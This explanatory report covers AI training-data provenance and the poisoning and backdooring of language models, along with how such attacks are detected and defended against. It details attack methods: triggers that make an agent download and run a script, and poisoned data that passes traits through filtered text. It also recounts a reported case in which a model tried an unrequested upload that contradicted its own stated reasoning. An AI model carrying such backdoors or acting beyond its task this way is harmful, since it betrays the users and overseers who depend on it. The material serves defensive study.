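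For each step, the record should therefore contain the root of the input data, the exact version of the filtering program, its settings, the number of items it removed and the root of the output data. The settings recorded should include those that look unrelated to content. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing how often a program retries a failed download can alter a dataset's composition, even if the sources and training code stay the same.

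People can edit a log after it is written. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that puts the log entries themselves into a Merkle tree and publishes its root on a blockchain, so that a later edit produces a mismatch. But if a program recorded the wrong filter settings in the first place, this check would not detect the error.

### How exact hashes shrink a dataset

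A hash check on downloaded images rejects every changed image, whether or not the change is harmful. Websites often resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper copies, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 copy of CC3M and found that 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have removed two-thirds of the dataset, mostly because of changed images rather than dead links. Rejecting those images would have added almost no protection, judging by the researchers' search of CC3M, which found only one repurchased domain with different pictures.

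Dead links alone can remove much of a dataset's content. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) checked 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses and found that over 20% of the content had gone. CommonPool's links seem to have failed faster than CC3M's, with 21.4% lost in two years against about 12% in five. This is partly because websites now block crawlers. Sites refused permission for 19.0% of CommonPool's failed links, and some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser. Leaving out the refusals still gives a loss of about 17%, so there must be other causes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own server or connection could have caused some of the errors.

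A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks, designed to stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses the image. COYO-700M includes one for each image. Because the hash tolerates small changes, an attacker can also alter an image in some ways without noticeably changing its hash.

| What the downloader receives | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Accepts | Accepts |
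| The same picture, compressed again | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| An advertisement from the domain's new owner | Rejects | Usually rejects |
| A poisoned picture made to match the original's fingerprint | Rejects | May accept |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack, but the hashes may still be useful for sorting. A team could accept exact matches automatically, then consider near matches only from domains that have not changed owners since the dataset's release. An attacker who broke into a website without buying it would get past that rule, so near matches would still be less secure than exact ones.

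Researchers who have the original files can version them with DVC or lakeFS, which create a fixed snapshot each time a user commits a change. A training run can then name the snapshot it used. This works well for data a team stores itself, but if the team gives the tool only a list of links to images, the tool preserves the list and not the images. *ScatSpotter* (2024) considers distributing public datasets over BitTorrent or IPFS. These networks derive a dataset's address from its contents, so altered data has a different address, though somebody still has to keep a copy online.

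Fixed versions also make it easier to correct a dataset openly. In August 2024 LAION reissued LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B, without the links to illegal images that researchers had found in it. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed (The Decoder, *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*). The new name also helps distinguish the versions, because if LAION had edited the old table in place, a developer who wrote "trained on LAION-5B" could have meant either one.

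### Lost records of origin and licence

A dataset's contents can stay the same while the record of who made it, and on what terms, gets lost. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, has audited how often this happens. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the listing on three sites.

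No licence was listed for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. The auditors cut the share with no known licence to about 30% by checking the papers and original pages. So most of the missing licences existed but were lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

The audit also found that the sites' listings were too permissive in 16–29% of cases. Those rates include datasets for which a site gave no licence but the authors had restricted use. Relying on a permissive label is riskier than the rates suggest. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, the auditors agreed about 176, found non-commercial or academic-only terms for 122, and found no licence for the data in the other 164. Contributors had often assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data.

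The figure of 122 depends partly on the auditors' decision to treat data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. The auditors acknowledge that it is disputed whether this restriction applies to people who did not generate the data themselves. The figures also date from 2023 and may have improved since.

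Origins were harder to recover than licences. Volunteers read about 500 papers to find out where the text had come from, because large collections tend to cite the previous collection rather than the original source. Recording the source when the dataset is built is much easier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) puts the source, the licence and a hash of the processing steps into each leaf of the Merkle tree, so nobody can drop or change them later without altering the root. The tree would also preserve an incorrect licence, which is a reason to have someone check a sample before computing it.

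### Why publishers often can't keep a snapshot

Storing the data would solve most of these problems, though publishers of large web datasets mostly don't do it. Storage is expensive, but copyright is probably the harder obstacle. Even one picture can involve several layers of rights. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* discusses a drawing in LAION's data based on a publicity photograph from a Star Wars film. The artist claims copyright in the drawing, the film company may have rights in the photograph, and a court might or might not accept the drawing as fair use. A publisher can't resolve such questions for each of five billion images.

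*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by including only images that its makers believe are in the public domain. They can therefore store the files themselves. If they have to remove an image, they use a similarity measure to choose a replacement from about 25 million others, though each replacement still requires a new root. Few developers could build a general-purpose model from public-domain material alone, which limits where this approach is practical.

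Keeping a fixed copy of a dataset can conflict with privacy. In their sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates, and they estimate that the full dataset links to at least 136,000 CVs of people they could have identified online. If someone takes such a picture down, the link stops working, but a snapshot would still contain the picture. California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves, but European data protection law covers personal information even if it was public, and gives people a right to have it deleted. A publisher that keeps a snapshot therefore needs a way to remove items from it.

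If a publisher erases an item from a dataset but keeps its leaf in the Merkle tree, everyone can still check the remaining items against the old root. However, somebody could guess a short item, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by hashing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes the usual remedy, adding a secret random number to the data before hashing. If the publisher destroys that number along with the item, nobody can use the leaf to confirm a guess. A lawyer would need to judge whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data.

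Outside archives preserve some of what publishers can't. In Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), about one in four web addresses in a sample was dead, but the Archive's stored copies reduced the unavailable share to one in ten. Images seem to fare worse. Hong and colleagues checked 1,000 of CommonPool's failed image links, and only 21.3% had any record in the Archive. The makers of B should not count on an archive to hold the missing pages of D.

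### Poison that was there from the start

A matching root, like any matching hash, shows that the data hasn't changed since somebody computed the root, not that the data was clean then. If a Wikipedia snapshot contains a false edit when a developer hashes it, every exact copy will contain the edit and pass the check. Likewise, if an attacker bought a domain before the maintainer collected images from it, any images the attacker put there will also pass.

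Some attacks don't rely on later changes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines comment sections and other places where the public can add text to someone else's website. An attacker can post on many such sites without buying a domain or predicting a snapshot, and if the text survives the filters, it enters the dataset as part of an ordinary page. A poisoned page could have reached D this way before B's makers collected it, and every hash in the tree would still match.

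## Judging whether data or a model has been poisoned

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than anyone could easily plant.

### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever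 the trigger appeared.

The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output. An increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share was:

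250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, which was normally 12 billion tokens. The poison was about 22 times more diluted in the largest model, yet the backdoor worked about as well. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

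Larger models learn more from each example, which probably offsets the extra clean data in their training sets. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour, though: producing gibberish, which is easy for a model to do and usually easy for a user to notice. The study also tested only models of up to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the largest models, and did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.

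### Harmful actions and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful behaviour and carried it through the later stages. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poison associated a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

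The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a command line. They trained it on example answers, on people's preferences between answers and on tasks that earned a reward for success. Here is how often the backdoor still worked at the end:

| Model size | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: ten unusual punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
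| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the shares of prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so single-attempt rates are lower. The file path is the more worrying trigger because it could appear naturally on the target company's computers, whereas an attacker would have to put the punctuation marks somewhere the agent would read them.

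The less conspicuous kind of poisoned document was also the more effective. Some documents were mock conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as a note on a software change, that presented the rule as a fact. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts using the mock conversations and 92.7% using the ordinary-looking texts.

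Much smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That dose is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A harmful action that has to survive later training therefore seems to need much more poison. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model at that dose and tried low doses only with the weaker trigger.

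The evidence on model size is mixed too. Hu and colleagues' attack was stronger on larger models, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite for a planted preference that needed no trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. None of these experiments pretrained a model larger than 13 billion weights, so claims about poisoning the biggest models this way are extrapolations.

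Ordinary testing would not have caught the backdoored agents. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poison does not have to mention the behaviour it causes. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from its teacher through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

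1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which affects its answers on other subjects. In their experiments, the trait did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

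Later studies found that the effect is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen model's rate of mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions at test time. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, so they called it an artifact of adapters. That conclusion seems too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer in a small model after training all its weights.

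Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They ran thousands of number-sequence experiments and counted the runs in which the student's preference for the target animal was stronger than every control student's. The last column gives the typical increase in those runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
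|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. When the effect between different base models is this small, the amount of data and the training settings could easily determine whether a study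 finds it.

Traits less harmless than a fondness for cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so it had acquired part of a backdoor without seeing the trigger or the response. In that experiment, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

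The same researchers steered another teacher model to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

A trait can cross between model families much more easily when the data is ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one of Google's Gemma models to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or that a language model flagged for any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like plain examples of short answers, such as one converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. Yet after fine-tuning on the Reagan set, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in about 80% of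 answers to the relevant questions.

Reading the text is therefore not enough when a model wrote it. If B's makers had used a model to write practice letters, their record for D should identify the exact model, its lineage and the instructions it was given. The instructions matter because the teacher in the Phantom Transfer experiments was an ordinary public model whose only fault was a hidden instruction. The clinic firm's bill of materials lists the models that generated training data as "unknown", so the firm can't rule out this kind of poisoning by having a doctor read a sample of D.

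### What each search method assumes

Someone who suspects poisoning can examine the training data, the model or both. Each method depends on a different assumption about the attack.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering unusual data | The training data | Poisoned examples look different from clean ones |
| Tracing behaviour to examples | The data, the model and a known bad output | A fairly small set of examples caused the output |
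| Searching for triggers | The model's weights | The trigger leaves signs that the search can recognise |
| Reading internal activity | The weights, and usually examples of the behaviour | Triggered inputs produce a distinctive pattern inside the model |

### Filtering the data

Draganov and colleagues tested two kinds of filter and gave each inside information. One looked for words that were unusually common, and could compare the poisoned set with a clean version of it. The other asked a language model to judge the examples, given a full description of the attack.

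| Data | Flagged by word filter | Flagged by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack with a planted trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, no inside information | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, with inside information | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data (false alarms), no inside information | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The filters work well against poisoned examples that contain something odd. Against Phantom Transfer they did little better than chance, and the uninformed judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. After the informed judge removed everything it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of its answers. When another model reworded every example instead, GPT-4.1 named him in 60%.

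These datasets were entirely poisoned. This matters because Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A supplier who generates a whole fine-tuning dataset could therefore use it, but a stranger who slips a few pages into a dataset probably couldn't.

Filtering may help more when the poisoned documents are few and conspicuous. If a filter catches 90% of them, an attacker who planted 250 has 25 left, well below the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor, but one who planted 2,500 still has 250. The amount of good data lost to filtering is probably acceptable. If web pages average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model would have trained on 260 million of them, and a 1% false-alarm rate would remove 2.6 million good pages. Developers of web datasets already discard far more than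 that for other reasons.

### Tracing an output back to its source

Suppose the clinic firm catches B leaving a drug warning out of a letter. B's makers could try to find the training examples responsible. In principle, they could remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the bad letter became less likely, but repeating that for every example would take far too much computation. Influence methods approximate the result by calculating how each example changed the model's weights during training, then looking for examples that changed them in a direction that makes the bad letter more likely.

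This helps only after someone has seen the bad behaviour, and the clinic firm can't do it alone because it doesn't have D. It should work best when a few pages caused the problem. In an attack like Phantom Transfer, thousands of bland answers each contribute a little, so the highest-ranked examples might look no more suspicious than the rest. Once someone knew the gibberish backdoor's trigger, a text search would be enough, since every poisoned document contains it.

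### Searching a model for triggers

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner works. It first prompts the suspect model to produce text freely, because models tend to memorise some of their training examples and may reproduce pieces of the poison. It then picks out recurring strings and ranks them by how they change the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one.

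Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss one that depends on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near matches. AI News' *microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and tokenizer, so a customer cannot use it on a hosted service. The scanner does not repair models, so the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

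A poisoned model's output does not always reveal the poison, although Microsoft's scanner starts by assuming that it will. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's first step, but it suggests that triggers based on tone or topic are much harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

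Someone checking a model for a backdoor may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the backdoors it studied. An attacker can train the model not to respond to these other words, so this helps most with carelessly made backdoors.

### Reading a model's internal activity

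A model's internal activity can reveal a trigger even when nobody knows what the trigger is. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports controlled experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that gave no hint of the trigger.

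A probe's AUROC doesn't give its false-alarm rate, and even a low rate can create a lot of work. If a clinic system writes a million letters a year and a probe wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 10,000 false alarms to check. A probe also reacts only when the trigger appears, so it can monitor a running system but can't certify beforehand that a model is clean. Nobody knows whether the same signal would appear in a different model family, or in a backdoor trained to evade that probe.

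Recognising a trigger is also easier than controlling the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activity into components called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the output. Other features, later in the models' processing, could be used to suppress the switch.

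### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Better tools will not find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two situations, under cryptographic assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

In one scenario, the investigator can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker starts with a normal classifier and adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid and the original model's answer otherwise. To find an input on which the two models differ, the investigator would have to forge a signature. If that is infeasible, so is detecting the backdoor by querying the model. Someone who could inspect the model itself might still notice the signature check.

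The stronger result holds even if the investigator has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers. One such method computes many waves of the form cos(g·x + b), where x is the input and g and b are random, and then learns how much weight to give each wave. An attacker who runs the training can draw the numbers g so that they have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input the right distance in that direction shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses each wave's sign and flips the model's answer.

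The attacker does the rest of the training honestly. To detect the backdoor, an investigator would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones, and the proof assumes this is infeasible because it would solve a hard lattice problem. If the assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general test that can certify any model regardless of what its maker did. It does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, since those models are trained differently.

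An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on training examples. Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples is enough to teach a model which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

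Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's result is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs the weights and a good supply of inputs already labelled as triggers. A firm won't have those inputs if it has no reason to suspect the model. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training texts around a secret. Still, the result gives buyers a reason to care who trained a model, because a stranger who posts pages that end up in D faces limits that a dishonest maker of B does not.

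### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) for problems where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule.

Suppose the correct rule is to multiply the input by 3, and the model does so except for a few secret inputs. One of these is 4, for which it returns 99 instead of 12. To find the correct answer for 4, the defender picks a random number, say 7, and runs the model on 11 (4 + 7) and 7. The outputs are 33 and 21, and their difference is the correct answer, 12. The attacker cannot prepare for this because the defender picks a new random number each time. A random number may occasionally lead to one of the secret inputs, so the defender repeats the process and takes the most common answer.

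The method works for linear rules and some more complicated ones, but the clinic firm can't use it on patient letters, because subtracting one letter from another doesn't produce a third. Defenders of language models have to rely on methods without such a guarantee. Hu and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary later training is not a dependable defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This reduced backdoors in the tested models even when the trigger was unknown.

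A backdoor may remain even after the attack rate falls. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents trained to print a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before carrying out the attack. The phrase shows whether a cleaned agent still recognises the trigger after it has stopped acting on it. Real attackers don't include such a phrase, so a firm that cleaned B could confirm little more than that B had stopped misbehaving in its tests.

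### Cohere's test of a Qwen model

Testers who catch a model misbehaving may still be unable to tell whether someone planted the behaviour. On 23 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model instead listed what was on the machine and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

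The request could be a deliberate "call home" mechanism. The address belonged to the model developer's cloud service, nobody had asked for an upload, and the model's written reasoning didn't mention it beforehand. Cohere said the request could have reached the server from an ordinary laptop. That would undermine the main privacy argument for running an open-weight model oneself.

The Alibaba model's reported attempt to send data to a Beijing server could also be left over from training. Developers train agents by having them complete tasks in thousands of practice environments. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere had seen its own models do strange things too.

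Cohere's follow-up test did not settle the question. Its researchers typed the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it, and some of the addresses it supplied were Alibaba's. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Cohere replied that the original attempt had involved no such help, and published its raw records. One researcher who analysed the records concluded that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract data, according to The Indian Express.

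The training-habit explanation fits the published evidence better because the model tried to send a short placeholder text rather than anyone's data, and nobody has identified a trigger. But a planted mechanism is still possible, since someone hiding one would want it to be rare and to look harmless. Cohere said it could not determine the cause. It also has a commercial interest in the matter. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere sells its own models to governments and businesses as a "sovereign" alternative.

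The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. At a rate of one in 100,000, a buyer who tested 10,000 actions would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need to test about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week, there could be as many as 100 attempts a week.

A firm can protect itself without knowing the cause. Cohere's isolated test environment would have stopped either a spying mechanism or a bad habit, and the clinic firm's decision to run C without internet access or a command line has the same effect. Determining which of the two was the cause would require records from Alibaba, such as the practice environments it used and the storage addresses in them.

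## Obtaining evidence of how a model was trained

Alibaba's records might explain why its model tried to reach a server in Beijing, but a buyer would need some reason to believe them, because developers write their own training records and can leave things out. With ordinary software, rebuilding the product and comparing hashes can settle such doubts, but this does not work for trained models. The substitutes all require trust in something else, such as a signing key or a chip manufacturer.

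### Why a second training run gives different weights

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

Training involves an enormous number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many small processing units, which may finish in a different order from one run to the next, and the order can change how the result is rounded. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the training software may choose a different routine for the same operation, and that a new driver can change how a routine does its arithmetic. A single rounding difference is tiny, but it slightly changes the weights from which the next step starts. Over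 millions of steps, two runs of the same training process diverge.

So if B's makers suspected an intruder and repeated the training on clean machines, a different hash would tell them nothing.

Developers can remove some of this variation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes runs that used the deterministic modes of NVIDIA's maths libraries where these applied, fixed the number of processor threads and turned off the automatic choice of routines. These settings were meant to make timings steadier, and some variation from scheduling remained. Such settings help most when the second party has the same hardware and software as the first. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a scheme meant to make training deterministic and reduce differences between types of hardware. If two machines calculate with more digits than they keep and then round, most of their differences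 disappear, though they can still round a value differently if it lies almost exactly halfway between two possible results.

Running a finished model has a similar problem, because a server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the sums and therefore the output. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that requiring identical hashes would reject every legitimate repeat of a step that varies by design. Its method instead accepts a repeat whose output is close enough to the original, using a measure and a limit the parties fix in advance.

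### What a signed training record contains

If nobody can reproduce a model's weights, the next best evidence is a trustworthy record of how it was trained. Efforts to produce one usually start with two frameworks from ordinary software, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). As Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) explain in *Atlas*, in-toto collects signed statements about each step and lets a project specify who may carry out which step, and in what order. SLSA offers staged guidance on protecting the build process and a format for recording how an artifact was built.

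*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using in-toto attestations for training. For B, the attestation might list the hash of A, the Merkle root of D, the version of the training script, the software environment, the main settings and the type of GPU. It would also contain the hash of the finished B, so nobody could attach it to another model. B's makers, or the platform they trained it on, would sign the attestation through Sigstore.

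Tan and colleagues propose that a company check these claims automatically before it admits a model. The check would allow the model, block it or hold it for a person to review. It would also scan the files, since many models arrive without signed claims. A strict version would hold C and most other models on the hub for review. The proposal is a position paper with no measurements yet, so the amount of work those reviews would create is unknown.

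The signature is only as reliable as the system that makes it. An intruder who controls the training cluster can add poisoned pages as the program loads D, then let the run finish and the normal process sign the result. The attestation would list the right dataset and script, and its signature would be valid. Similarly, TanStack's own release system signed malicious versions of its packages. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto move the problem from the artifact to whoever attests to it. The attestation is still useful, because a buyer can hold a named signer responsible, and an outsider who only swaps the file on the hub cannot produce it.

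Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that the two frameworks can only represent steps with a single parent, which would rule out merged models. This claim seems too strong, because at least one training platform already produces in-toto records that cover both a dataset and a base model.

### Records signed by hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor hashes the software that starts there and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. A training program running there can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to what the processor signs. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine then can't alter the run without changing a hash.

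Laminator and Atlas both work this way. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models on GPUs. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper method that needs no special hardware.

| System | Who or what vouches for the record | What the record binds together | Added time | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel processor | Training data, model design, settings and finished model | At most 0.32% | Image classifier with 14.7 million weights, no GPU |
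| Atlas | Intel processor | Inputs, outputs, state of the process and records of earlier steps | Under 8% | Fine-tuning BERT and a reranking model, GPU work not covered |
| PAL\*M | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 GPU | Starting model, data as the program reads it, settings, finished model and state of the GPU | 0.01–5.6% for training, at most 2.3% for fine-tuning | Training a 124-million-weight model, fine-tuning one with 8 billion |
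| AIBoMGen | The operator of the training platform | Input files, settings, software environment and finished model | About 0.4 seconds per job | Short TensorFlow jobs on one RTX 3060 GPU |

The percentages for Laminator and PAL\*M exclude the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the researchers compared each job with the same job already running inside one. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this overhead was below 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2. Working without a GPU is a much bigger limitation. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, a text classifier with 2 million weights took 59 hours to train, so training a large language model this way would be infeasible.

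PAL\*M also guards against tampering when a dataset is too big for the protected memory. If the program hashes the whole file at the start and reads records from the disk later, an intruder can replace some of them in between. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order. Suppose three records have hashes of 7, 12 and 30, and the system keeps only the remainder after dividing their product by 101. The product is 2,520, so the remainder is 96. If someone changes the last record and its hash becomes 31, the remainder is 79. The real system divides by a 2,048-bit number and hashes each record together with its position, so that nobody can swap two records unnoticed.

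This takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds per record. That adds little to training time, since each record already needs a lot of computation. It took up 38% of the running time in dataset preparation, which involves little work per record. But a dataset needs to be prepared only once, and everyone who trains on it later can use the same record.

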